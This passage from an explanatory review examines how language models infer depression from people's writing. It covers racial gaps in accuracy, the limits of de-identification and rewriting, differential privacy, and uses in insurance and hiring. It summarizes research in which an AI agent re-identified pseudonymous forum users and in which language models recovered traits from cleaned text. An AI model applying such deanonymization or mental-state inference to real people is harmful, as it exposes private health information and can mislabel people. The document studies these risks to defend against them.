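A correlation of 0.39 means that in 100 random pairs of people, the model would give the more depressed person the higher score about 63 times. At 0.13, it would do so about 54 times, compared with 50 by chance. Training on Black participants' posts did not help, although more representative training data is the usual remedy for such a gap. The model trained on those posts did somewhat better on White participants than on Black ones.

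The individual signs of depression also differed by race. Only White participants used "I" more as their depression scores rose. But Black participants used "I" more overall, so a system that treats the word as a sign of depression could give them higher scores whether or not they were depressed. Of the 23 negative topics associated with depression in the whole sample, five, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, were associated with it only among White participants.

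Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting is a more likely explanation. Facebook posts are public and give little context, and people who face discrimination have extra reason to keep distress for private conversations. He adds that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, so newer models might work better on Black writers' language. BERT's training data can't explain the whole result, because the word-and-topic models did not use BERT and showed the same gap.

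The questionnaire may be part of the problem. In *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, Gupta reports that Ryan Boyd, a psychologist not involved in the study, said standard depression questionnaires may not work well for some groups, such as Black men. If so, even a model that judged depression perfectly would match those groups' questionnaire scores poorly. The study can't separate these explanations. Testing private messages against clinical interviews would help by changing both the setting and the measure.

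Evidence from other settings suggests that the problem isn't limited to Facebook, though it doesn't always take the same form:

- Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used the DAIC-WOZ interviews. A trained classifier did worse for African American and Hispanic participants than for White ones. GPT-4o-mini did better than the classifier, particularly for Hispanic participants, but gaps between racial groups remained, and telling it to treat everyone equally did not reliably reduce them. The data included only nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression, so one person could change the result for either group a great deal.
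- *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* reports that race affected how some markers tracked symptoms, mainly because White participants differed from everyone else. Gender did not have this effect. Nor did race matter for the markers of hallucinations, suspiciousness or disordered thought.

Most studies could not have detected such a gap. Bleuze and colleagues found that 43 of the 201 studies reported any demographic information about participants and 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five mentioned fairness between groups, and only some of those gave separate results. None described a rigorous trial of a system in realistic clinical conditions. Because researchers checked so little, these counts can't establish how biased the models were. The counts also stop at 2024, when most studies still used BERT and related models. For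 now, an overall accuracy figure is unproven for any group without its own results.

### Whether low accuracy protects people

A flag that is right only one time in six might seem too unreliable to threaten anyone's privacy. Exposure requires a correct inference, so the 3,128 false flags in the example expose nobody's depression. The 608 people correctly flagged are also partly protected, because anyone who sees a flag should still assume it's probably wrong.

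The harm depends on what people do with the label. An employer who rejects all 3,736 flagged applicants turns away those who are well along with those who are depressed. Applicants may never learn that the label exists. To contest it, they might have to hand over medical records or answer questions about sleep and mood, which would expose more private information than the flag did.

A true label also does harm by revealing something the person had chosen not to share. Suppose a false label therefore does only a fifth as much harm on average. There are about five false labels for every true one, so false labels would still do about as much harm in total as true ones. False labels may also be more common for some groups than others. Junias and colleagues cite work in which language models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black,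 unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients.

Errors also make a label less useful, which should limit how often people use it. The employer turns away 3,128 people who are not depressed and 608 who are depressed but might have done the job well. An employer who understood this would have little reason to pay for the flags.

That works only if the test's users suffer from its mistakes and find out about them. A clinic that phones every flagged patient spends staff time on each false alarm and soon learns how common they are. An employer with 200 applicants for each job loses very little by rejecting a good one and never sees how that person would have done. The seller with the list of 1,000 people makes money despite 700 errors. A buyer may not even know the positive predictive value if the vendor quotes only sensitivity or overall accuracy. Errors therefore discourage the clinic more than the employer,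 even though a false alarm means only an unnecessary phone call for the patient, while the applicant loses a job.

Raising specificity from 0.66 to 0.95 at the same sensitivity would cut the false labels from 3,128 to 460, but the model would still expose the same 608 people. Those people would also find it harder to deny the label, because 57% of flags would be correct instead of 16%.

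## Whether removing names or rewriting the text protects the writer

Removing names makes it harder to find out who wrote a text but does little to hide the writer's mental state. Yet companies have treated data without names, email addresses or phone numbers as safe to share, analyze and make money from, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026).

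### What standard de-identification removes

US hospitals and insurers that share patient data for research must first de-identify it under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* explains that they can do this in two ways. One is Expert Determination, in which a qualified person certifies that the risk of re-identification is acceptably low. The other is Safe Harbor, which requires the organization to remove 18 types of identifier:

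- names
- places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a ZIP code can usually stay
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, such as license plates and serial numbers
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
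- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The organization must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Safe Harbor gives organizations legal certainty, but *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that even the ZIP code rule can hinder public health studies.

Software usually removes the identifying details. It uses a trained model to find names, places and dates, and a set of rules to catch patterns such as phone numbers, then replaces them with labels or pseudonyms. Pseudonyms keep the text readable and make a real name that the software missed look like another invented one. But if the same pseudonym appears on everything a person wrote, a reader can still collect all of that person's writing. Both the software and the hand-checked answer keys that developers test it against miss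 identifiers, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026).

Suppose that a patient sends this invented message to a clinic:

> This is Marta Lindqvist, born 4/12/1986, record 558213. Sorry I missed the Dayton appointment on May 6. I got as far as the car. I've been waking at four since March and I just lie there till the kids need shoes. I've stopped going to choir. They've found another alto anyway. My number's 937-555-0142 but give the slot to someone who'd get some use out of it.

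After software has removed every listed identifier, it reads:

> This is [NAME], born [DATE], record [NUMBER]. Sorry I missed the [PLACE] appointment on [DATE]. I got as far as the car. I've been waking at four since [DATE] and I just lie there till the kids need shoes. I've stopped going to choir, they've found another alto anyway. My number's [PHONE] but honestly give the slot to someone who'd get some use out of it.

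The edited message still contains the early waking, the withdrawal from choir and the low opinion of herself. The only useful evidence removed is "March", which showed how long the sleep problem had lasted. Anyone in the choir could also still identify the writer, because they would know which alto with young children had stopped coming. If she is the only one who fits that description, the last item on the list arguably covers it, but software that looks for names and numbers would miss it.

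Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, measured how much diagnostic information remains after this kind of editing. They asked GPT-5 to diagnose the patients in 90 case histories from a psychiatric textbook. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the textbook's diagnoses, GPT-5 scored 0.665 with the original histories and 0.618 after software had masked the identifiers. Clinicians wrote these histories to illustrate diagnoses, so they contain far more evidence than a typical message. But Ding and colleagues' Instagram study showed that de-identified messages can also be informative.

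Deleting tweets about mental health doesn't protect the writer much either. It lowered the AUC of Weerasinghe and colleagues' best depression classifier only from 0.864 to 0.851.

Tools for anonymizing psychiatric notes deliberately preserve the diagnosis, because researchers can't learn much from the notes without it. Lim and Kim's tool, Anonpsy, turns a case history into a diagram of symptoms, treatments, diagnoses and their timing. It then changes surrounding details, such as the patient's job or the events that led to an episode, and writes a new history from the altered diagram. Five psychiatrists diagnosed ten cases about as well from Anonpsy's versions as from the originals (0.719 and 0.725 on the same scale).

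For another ten cases, the psychiatrists rated the risk that someone would recognize the patient. Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.54 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for rewrites by the same language model without the diagram. These ratings are opinions about similarity, since nobody tried to find a real patient. Two psychiatrists still gave one Anonpsy version a 3 because it mentioned Lyme disease, a rare diagnosis that clinicians tend to remember a patient by. Information that a clinical tool has to keep can also help to identify someone.

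### Linking a text to a person

The most serious harms usually require both an inference about the writer's mental state and a link to the writer's name. For example, an employer can't reject an applicant because of a text unless it can link the text to that applicant.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how well Safe Harbor prevents such links. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital and removed the identifiers with standard software. They trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, local income, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, it had an AUC of 0.78 with the de-identified notes and 0.83 with the originals. The diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, so it is a weak clue to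 where a patient lives.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from information that Safe Harbor leaves in. The small gap between 0.78 and 0.83 is weaker support for this than it looks. Even the original notes didn't reliably reveal the borough, so removing identifiers could not have made much difference.

When the researchers used the predictions to search a patient database, their best attack identified the right person 0.34% of the time, 37 times better than guessing the most common answers. The test made the attack easier by assuming that the database contained every patient. But a real attacker could also use other information, such as social media, instead of choosing at random among the matching patients. The model was an old design with 110 million parameters, and a current one would probably do better.

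Pseudonymous online profiles can be much easier to link to real people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

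Those users had not been trying to hide, and the researchers had left in details such as the users' institutions. Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision was 72% to 90%. They also tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of the 33 who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

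None of these profiles came from a mental health forum. Someone who opens a new account to write about depression may not mention an employer or field of work, which would make them harder to find than a programmer who has discussed work for ten years. People are also much easier to identify when they have written more. In another experiment, the researchers split each person's Reddit comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48% of those with ten or more.

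### When someone can do both

Multiplying the two chances gives a rough estimate of how often a depressed writer is exposed by name:

exposure by name = chance of a correct link × chance of a correct inference

Suppose a dataset contains text by 5,000 people, 400 of whom are depressed, and a model flags 76% of those 400, the pooled sensitivity from Fisher and colleagues. The table combines that figure with different chances of correctly linking text to its writer. It is an illustration and doesn't predict results for any real dataset.

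| Who has the text | Chance of a correct link | Chance of a correct inference | Depressed people exposed by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with de-identified hospital notes | 0.0034 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Outsider with pseudonymous profiles, lowest Reddit result | 0.25 | 0.76 | 76 |
| Outsider with pseudonymous profiles, Hacker News result | 0.67 | 0.76 | 204 |
| Company that holds the accounts | 1 | 0.76 | 304 |

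The company in the last row doesn't need to re-identify the writer. A messaging service, a chatbot provider or an employer that runs an email system already knows whose account it is, or can at least act on the account directly. Removing names protects people from outsiders who obtain a copy of the text, but not from the company unless it also gives up its own link between text and account.

Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent, meaning that a model infers the mood of easily linked writers no better or worse than anyone else's. This is doubtful because a long posting history can help with both linking and inference. Suppose half the writers post a lot, with a 90% chance of a correct link and a 90% chance of a correct inference. The other half post little, with chances of 10% and 50%. Multiplying the averages (50% and 70%) gives 35%, but the average chance that both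 are correct is 43%.

A flag that comes with a name is still usually wrong. If 10% of the names are incorrect, the positive predictive value of 16% from the earlier example falls to about 15%. Wrong links also harm people who did not write the posts. Each of the agent's 25 wrong answers named such a person, who would have received any depression flag meant for the writer.

### How well anonymization tools work

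In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tools for removing identifying information. They took profiles of real people from US census data, added invented names and contact details, and had a language model write medical conversations, chatbot exchanges and meetings based on them. Each text contained several traits, such as occupation, marital status and date of birth. Some texts stated the traits plainly, others put them in unusual forms such as slang or odd formatting, and others only implied them.

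After each tool had cleaned the texts, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to try to recover the details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough traits to give at least about a one in five chance of picking that person out of the US population. The table includes some of the individual tools and a repeated rewriting method by Staab and colleagues, which the researchers tested separately.

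| What was done to the text | Stated plainly | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Microsoft's Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, exact traits known | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, 5 of the 15 traits known | 44% | 64% | 22% |
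| Repeated rewriting, general-purpose list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

These percentages are higher than they would be for typical people, because the researchers chose profiles whose traits almost singled them out. The comparisons between tools are more informative. Azure did best of the 12 tools, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 kept more of the original and still removed most plainly stated identifiers.

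The last column matters most for mental states, since people often imply them without stating them. On average, the tools reduced re-identification from implied traits by only four percentage points, from 32% to 28%. Depression was not among the traits, so the benchmark can't show how well any tool hides it. But a tool that misses an implied occupation seems unlikely to flag "I got as far as the car" as a sign of depression.

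### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

In repeated rewriting, one model guesses the writer's traits and identifies the passages that led to each guess. A second model rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. This was by far the best defense in the benchmark, but only when the system was given the traits to hide. A person using it to hide depression would therefore have to list depression as one of those traits.

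A rewrite of the clinic message that hid the writer's depression might read, "I'm sorry I missed my appointment. Please offer the next one to someone else." This version removes the waking at four, the choir and the feeling of being a waste of a slot, and with them everything that might have led the clinic to call back.

In *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*, Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) object that rewriting therapy transcripts may obscure the wording that clinicians and models need for a diagnosis. They add that researchers had not yet tested rewriting on conversations. Obscuring that wording is also what protects someone who wants to hide a condition. A rewrite can't both hide depression from an insurer's model and reveal it to a clinic's model if the two receive the same text.

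Rewriting can also change the facts by accident. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, warn that de-identification with language models can alter clinically relevant details, and they developed a measure to detect such changes. Lim and Kim give the example of a rewrite that turns delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur. On their 90 textbook cases, GPT-5's diagnostic score was 0.554 after unrestricted rewriting and 0.567 after Anonpsy, compared with 0.618 after simple masking. So rewriting removed more diagnostic information than masking, but most of that information survived.

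### Changing the style

A writer could instead leave most of the text alone and try to mislead the classifier. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this on Twitter users whom their classifiers had flagged as depressed. They replaced the tweets that contributed most to the flag with tweets typical of the comparison group, many of them full of emoji and cheerful abbreviations. On average, replacing 3% to 4% of a person's tweets reversed the result. Reversing a flag for post-traumatic stress disorder took 6% to 7%.

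These users had each posted more than 1,500 tweets, so replacing even 3% means replacing at least 45. The researchers also assumed that users could consult the classifier they were trying to fool, or a similar one. They did not measure how much meaning was lost, but each replacement removed a user's whole tweet and substituted one written by someone else.

This result may not carry over to today's general models. The classifiers relied on word counts and topics, so a few dozen tweets containing "lol" could offset the signs of depression elsewhere. A general model can give weight to a single passage about waking at four in the morning, even if the rest of the text is cheerful. Lee and colleagues' interview study also found that most of the usable information was in the symptoms people described, which a change of style would not remove.

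### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. It works by adding random noise. For any possible result, such as a particular trained model, the method must satisfy this condition:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

P means probability, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Ignoring δ, including a person can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and about 148 times as likely when ε is 5. When ε is 50, the limit is about 5 × 10²¹ times, which guarantees almost nothing.

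Abdelkadir, Ratnam and colleagues (2026), in *FedMental*, tested what this protection does to depression detection. They trained models on the tweets of people who had announced a depression diagnosis and of people who had not. Each user's tweets stayed on a separate simulated device, which sent only changes to the model to a central server. In the private versions, the device limited the size of those changes and added noise before sending them. These are the results for one type of model, BERT, with 70% of the devices taking part in each round of noisy training:

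| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| All tweets in one place | 78.9 |
| On simulated devices, no noise | 77.6 |
| With noise, ε = 100 | 68.0 |
| With noise, ε = 50 | 50.6 |
| With noise, ε = 10 | 38.6 |
| With noise, ε = 5 | 34.9 |

The paper's summary reports a loss of up to 27 points, which is the drop in F1 from 77.6 to 50.6 at ε = 50. At ε = 5, which gives stronger protection, F1 fell to 34.9, a loss of 43 points. F1 here is averaged over both groups, and a model that labeled everyone in this test set as not depressed would score exactly 34.9, so the noise had left the model unable to tell the groups apart. For suicide risk on Reddit, the model did better at ε = 50, with an F1 of 65.6, but it also became useless at ε = 10 and below.

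Abdelkadir and colleagues examined which words the models relied on. At an ε of 100, 16% of the top 50 words were related to health or negative emotion, such as "prescribed", "aching" and "vanish". At an ε of 10, the important words included "Egypt", "penguins" and "witchcraft". Signs of depression are rare in ordinary tweets, so the noise obscured them before it obscured more common patterns. A larger dataset would probably reduce this effect, because each person would affect the result less.

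Even when it works, differential privacy protects only the people whose posts trained the model, not those whose posts a company later runs through it. A company could use a highly accurate depression detector that satisfies the guarantee to infer whether each user of a service is depressed. And a company that wants to profile people has no reason to train with differential privacy, because it makes the model worse.

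Some tools try to protect the writer by randomly replacing words with related ones. Krčo and colleagues tested one of these, TEM, in a benchmark of 12 tools. After TEM processed texts with explicitly stated details, GPT-4.1 could still re-identify 88% of the people, by far the worst result in the benchmark.

### Keeping the text on the writer's device

Federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, reduced accuracy only slightly when Abdelkadir and colleagues added no noise. Their best federated model for depression reached an F1 of 83.2, compared with 85.6 for the best model trained in one place, and the difference across seven types of model was not statistically significant. *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024) describes this kind of training on smartphones.

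When a model is trained on users' phones, their posts stay there, but the model updates sent to the server can still leak some of the content. More importantly, the finished model can still detect depression. If an app calculates a depression score on the phone and sends it to the company, the company learns the writer's estimated mental state without seeing any messages. A reviewer should therefore ask what leaves the device as well as where the text is stored.

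Running the whole chatbot on the user's own computer protects much more, because neither the text nor any estimate has to leave that computer. The user may have to accept a weaker model. Anonpsy runs locally for privacy, but Lim and Kim used a machine with four professional graphics cards.

A compromise is to clean the text on the device and send only the cleaned version to a stronger model elsewhere. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) tests this approach. When the software replaced every sensitive value with a broader category, such as an exact age with an age band, neither of two strong attacking models recovered anything by the paper's strict measure. But the cleaned texts scored only 0.033 on questions about exact values. That score understates their usefulness, as the paper acknowledges, because an answer with the correct age band counts as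 wrong. The software also generalizes only the values on its list, so it would leave in a detail such as waking at four unless that was listed.

### What people manage on their own

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 US adults short texts that each implied one trait, such as age, location, occupation or relationship status. The participants first estimated which traits a model could infer and did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that trait, without changing the text's meaning.

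People's own rewrites worked 28% of the time, more often than those by Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details, but less often than ChatGPT's. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better.

People would probably do worse on their own, because in this study the researchers told them which traits to hide. Depression was not one of those traits, and the strategies that worked better may not work for it. Changing "Dayton" to "a city in Ohio" hides the city, but describing a sleep problem vaguely, as in "I haven't been sleeping well", still reveals a symptom. The writer of the clinic message would have to leave the sleep problem out. She would also have to realize that the car and the choir were signs of depression, which someone describing an ordinary week might not.

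### A test before releasing a text dataset

Before publishing text, an organization should check separately for identifiers and for inferences, because a dataset can pass one check and fail the other. Both checks should use the exact cleaned text planned for release and the strongest models available at the time.

In an identifier check, an independent team tries to identify the writers from the text and anything else an outsider could obtain. The dataset fails if the team recovers any direct identifier, or if any writer's estimated chance of being correctly identified exceeds a set limit. Krčo and colleagues use 20%, which matches common advice that at least five people should fit any description in a release. They call this lenient and cite humanitarian guidance that sets the limit at 5%. The lower limit makes more sense for text that may reveal mental illness.

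In an inference check, a sample of the writers completes a questionnaire such as the PHQ-8, and the organization keeps the scores separate from the text. A model then estimates from the cleaned text who scored 10 or more. No accepted standard defines failure, but a reasonable rule is that the dataset fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's improvement in AUC over a prediction based on age and gender is above zero.

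A small test could easily miss a real signal, so a pass is informative only if the sample is large enough. With 100 people above the cut-off and 100 below, an AUC of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction. The organization should also report results by group, because an overall average could hide a failure for one group.

If nobody can collect questionnaire scores, the organization can compare a model's estimates before and after cleaning the text. If the estimates hardly change, the cleaning has left in place the signs the model relies on, and the dataset should count as having failed. This comparison doesn't show whether the estimates are correct.

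A dataset that fails the identifier check should not be released. One that passes it but fails the inference check should not be published openly, because anyone who later identifies a writer could also infer that person's mental state. Data collected for depression research will nearly always fail the inference check, since data that passed would be useless to researchers. The organization can still give access to approved researchers who work on its own secure system and agree not to identify anyone. It can then withdraw access if a later model makes the writers easier to identify, which it couldn't do if people had already downloaded the data.

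## Checking uses in insurance and hiring

There is very little public evidence that insurers or employers infer depression from people's ordinary writing. They do use related systems, such as software that summarizes medical records and personality tests that ask about mood, and someone who reads a report on one of these may conclude that depression detectors are in routine use. A reviewer should therefore give each claim one of three grades. A documented deployment is a use that a company, its customers or experts in its industry have confirmed. A product for sale is a system that a vendor offers, without public evidence of who uses it. A technical possibility is a use that somebody has proposed, patented or tested in research, but that no organization is confirmed to have adopted.

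| Use | Grade | What the system reads |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing medical records for life insurers | Documented deployment | Doctors' statements and test results |
| Predicting hospital visits from insurance claims and purchased lifestyle data | Documented deployment (2018) | Hobbies, subscriptions, medical claims |
| Setting health insurance prices from a data broker's health scores | Technical possibility, under test in 2018 | Property, court and other non-medical records |
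| Flagging distress or fraud from the language of an insurance claim | Technical possibility | Tone and hesitation |
| Checking life insurance applicants' posts for signs of depression | Technical possibility | Social media |
| Screening job applicants on personality scales close to depression and anxiety | Documented deployment | Choices between ready-made statements |
| Scoring job interviews on the same scales | Product for sale | Transcripts of spoken answers |
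| Running a depression detector on applicants' posts or emails | Technical possibility | Ordinary text |

None of the documented deployments infers a mental state from ordinary text. The interview product comes closest, but it scores personality, and it does so from transcripts of answers to an employer's questions.

Industry sources often group AI uses that companies are only considering with those they have adopted. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) covers uses "under consideration or used" and mostly doesn't separate the two. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers, 84% of which used AI or machine learning. The survey's more specific figures, such as the 61% of individual health insurers reported for AI in disease management, include companies that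 were only exploring the use. None of these figures is about inferring mental states.

### Medical records in life insurance

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone and at what price. Life insurers often ask an applicant's doctor for a statement, and language models now summarize these statements for underwriters. *AI in Life & Health Underwriting*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, reports that the industry has widely accepted this kind of document processing. Hilton (2026) is more cautious in *AI and life insurance*, quoting Michael Niemerg, a data science director at the actuarial firm Milliman, who said insurers were "still very much experimenting" with AI in underwriting.

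In Gen Re's account, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Software converts scanned pages into text.
2. A model translates the text if necessary and summarizes it in a standard format.
3. The model points out missing or inconsistent evidence.
4. The model may help to organize the information by risk, but an underwriter makes the decision.

Summarizing a recorded diagnosis is not mental-state inference, because a clinician has already made the judgment. But a summary can add a diagnosis that the clinician didn't make. If a doctor wrote "tearful today, sleeping badly since the divorce" and the summary lists "depression", an underwriter who reads only the summary can't tell that the diagnosis came from the model. A summary can also exaggerate a real diagnosis. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the severity of depression from psychiatrists' notes, most of its errors were overestimates.

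Gen Re recommends human checks because models can invent details and because a misread word in a scan can carry through to the summary. But these checks reduce the savings. Niemerg asked how much insurers had really automated if underwriters still had to verify every fact, and said that fully automated decisions by generative AI were years away. Hilton reports tests in which small or irrelevant changes to the input altered the model's decision.

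Life insurers also have less need than most organizations to infer depression from ordinary writing. According to Hilton, they have gained access over the past decade to prescription histories, medical claims and electronic health records. An antidepressant prescription is usually better evidence of depression than the tone of someone's posts, although doctors also prescribe these drugs for anxiety and pain.

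Two other uses in the Academy's paper come closer to mental-state inference. In one, software sorts insurance claims by analyzing tone and hesitation to flag "emotionally urgent" cases or possible fraud. A widow who hesitates over the date of her husband's death might show the same signs as someone inventing a story, so the software could send her to a fraud investigator instead of a sympathetic claims handler. The paper acknowledges that misclassifying claims can delay payouts, but it doesn't name any insurer that uses the method or give accuracy figures.

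The other use is in health insurance, where AI might identify diagnoses that doctors have missed so that members can get care. This would mean inferring an unstated condition, though the paper doesn't mention depression there. It separately lists AI-guided mental health screening as a future benefit for members. If members knowingly answer questions about their symptoms, the result depends on what they disclose, and they can decline to take part.

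### Predictions from purchases and posts

One often-cited prediction about depression in insurance is based on shopping, not text. Scientific American's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details about You*, a reprint of a 2018 investigation by ProPublica and NPR, reported that women who bought plus-size clothing were "considered at risk of depression". The article did not name a company that makes this prediction or report how often it is right. Even if buyers of plus-size clothing are more likely than average to be depressed, most of them may well not be depressed, and some are buying for someone else.

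The investigation documented other practices in more detail. Erin Kaufman, a former Aetna data analyst, said the insurer obtained a data broker's information on millions of Americans, including their hobbies and magazine subscriptions, and merged it with patient records. Aetna confirmed it combined such data to predict repeat emergency visits and hospital admissions. It said it used the results to offer members help, not for pricing or underwriting.

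LexisNexis, a data company, used 442 non-medical attributes to predict people's health costs, stress levels and motivation to stay healthy, among other things, and sold the resulting scores. It said it had validated the scores against claims and clinical data, but it would not share its methods. It also said its contracts prohibited using the scores in pricing, but it would not provide a contract. Milliman was already using the scores, though their use in pricing was still only a possibility. When the reporter asked a Milliman employee whether the scores would help to set prices, he replied that "there could be an opportunity".

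Optum, which belongs to the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, came closer to using ordinary text. In 2016 it applied for a patent on collecting people's posts from sites such as Facebook and Twitter and linking them to their medical and payment records. A spokesperson said the application went nowhere. Optum still said in its marketing that it combined claims and clinical information with "social media interactions", but the investigation did not establish what those were or whether anyone analyzed their wording. All of these findings date from 2018 and don't show what the companies do now.

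US law restricts only some of these uses. The Affordable Care Act bars insurers in the individual and small-group health markets from refusing people with existing conditions or charging them more. Experts told the reporters that insurers could still use personal data in marketing and in pricing some other plans. HIPAA protects medical information, but not a broker's guess about someone's health based on shopping records.

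Life insurers have more freedom to price by health. ThinkAdvisor's *Life Insurers Can Use Social Media Data in Underwriting. Should They?* (2019), a commentary by a marketing executive, noted that the practice had never been illegal. It said insurers had until then mostly looked at applicants' accounts when they suspected fraud, for example if someone who appeared inactive posted skydiving pictures. It predicted that AI would make wider checks practical, and gave the example of a bartender, sober for ten years, whom an insurer might mistake for a heavy drinker because his phone was in a bar every night. It named no insurer that looked for depression in posts.

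Low accuracy may not stop insurers from trying this. An insurer, like the seller with the list of 1,000 people, could profit from scores that are wrong about most of the people they flag, so the legal rules are important.

### The rules in New York and Colorado

In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services told life insurers in a circular letter not to use an outside data source, such as social media, unless they could establish that it did not discriminate unlawfully, directly or as a proxy for a protected trait such as race. An insurer that turns down an applicant or charges more because of such data must explain the decision and identify the source. In July 2024, the department issued another circular on AI and outside data, which also covers underwriting and pricing in other kinds of insurance, but neither letter bans the use of social media.

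Colorado has regulated life insurers' use of outside data since November 14, 2023. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, insurers must report how they review their AI models and how they use outside data, which may include social media habits, purchases and court records. They must also set up a system for managing the risks. Colorado scheduled similar rules for health and auto insurers for October 15, 2025.

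These rules might not stop a life insurer from estimating that an applicant is depressed. Life insurers can generally consider mental health history if they can justify doing so with evidence about risk. The rules mainly affect how an insurer obtains and defends its estimate. An applicant in New York who learns that an old post raised their premium can at least dispute what the post meant.

### How a personality test can act as a depression test

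An employer can disadvantage depressed applicants without asking anyone about depression. Suppose the writer of the Sunday message applies for an office job and takes a personality test. For one question, the writer has to pick the statement that fits better, "I expect most things to turn out well" or "I finish what I start." After a month of bad sleep, the writer picks the second, and keeps rejecting the cheerful statements in later questions. The employer receives a low optimism score, not a diagnosis, but the answers that lowered the score came from the same pessimism and low energy that depression questionnaires cover.

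The effect on hiring can be large. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants are depressed and their optimism scores average one standard deviation below everyone else's. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 31% of the other applicants would reject 69% of the depressed ones. The employer would turn away 55 depressed people and 284 others without trying to detect depression. The one-standard-deviation gap is an assumption, so a real test might have a much smaller effect.

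Software that scores interviews can do the same by transcribing an applicant's answers and matching phrases to personality traits. An applicant who says "I managed to get through it" about a difficult project might score lower on positivity than one who says "I loved the challenge". The first applicant may be depressed or modest, or may have had a worse project.

### The complaint against Aon

In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the consulting company Aon. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, the ACLU alleges that Aon deceptively marketed its hiring tests as fair and free of bias. It argues that two of the tests, ADEPT-15 and vidAssess-AI, are likely to disadvantage autistic people and people with depression or anxiety.

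ADEPT-15 is a personality test that takes about half an hour. Applicants see pairs of statements, choose the one they agree with more and say how strongly they agree. They can't skip a pair or reject both statements. An algorithm uses their earlier answers to pick later pairs from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. The test produces scores for up to 15 traits. Aon offered it for every kind of job and every level of seniority.

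The argument about depression rests on two of the traits, "Positivity" (how happy, optimistic and resilient someone is) and "Composure" (how calm and relaxed they are). Aon modeled both on neuroticism, a standard personality trait that Aon's technical documentation defines as a tendency to feel unpleasant emotions easily, including anxiety and depression. The ACLU also cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which people with depression and anxiety scored high on neuroticism. An applicant who took the test recalled statements about difficulty controlling emotions and not knowing why one gets angry, though the exact wording may have differed.

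This makes the overlap plausible, but the complaint contains no ADEPT-15 scores from people with depression. It compares the test side by side with clinical questionnaires only for autism. Aon's marketing included a case study in which applicants who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others, but the passage the complaint quotes doesn't separate depression from physical disabilities. Applicants may also hide a mental illness from an employer, which would put them in the comparison group. The dispute would be much easier to settle if Aon published scores for applicants with and without depression.

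The complaint makes a stronger case about how Aon checked the test. Aon's 166-page technical documentation describes one measure against disability bias, which was to have outside lawyers review the test's statements. Its examples are changes to words such as "seeing" and "hearing", which concern physical disabilities. According to the ACLU, the documentation doesn't mention any review by psychologists who know about mental illness.

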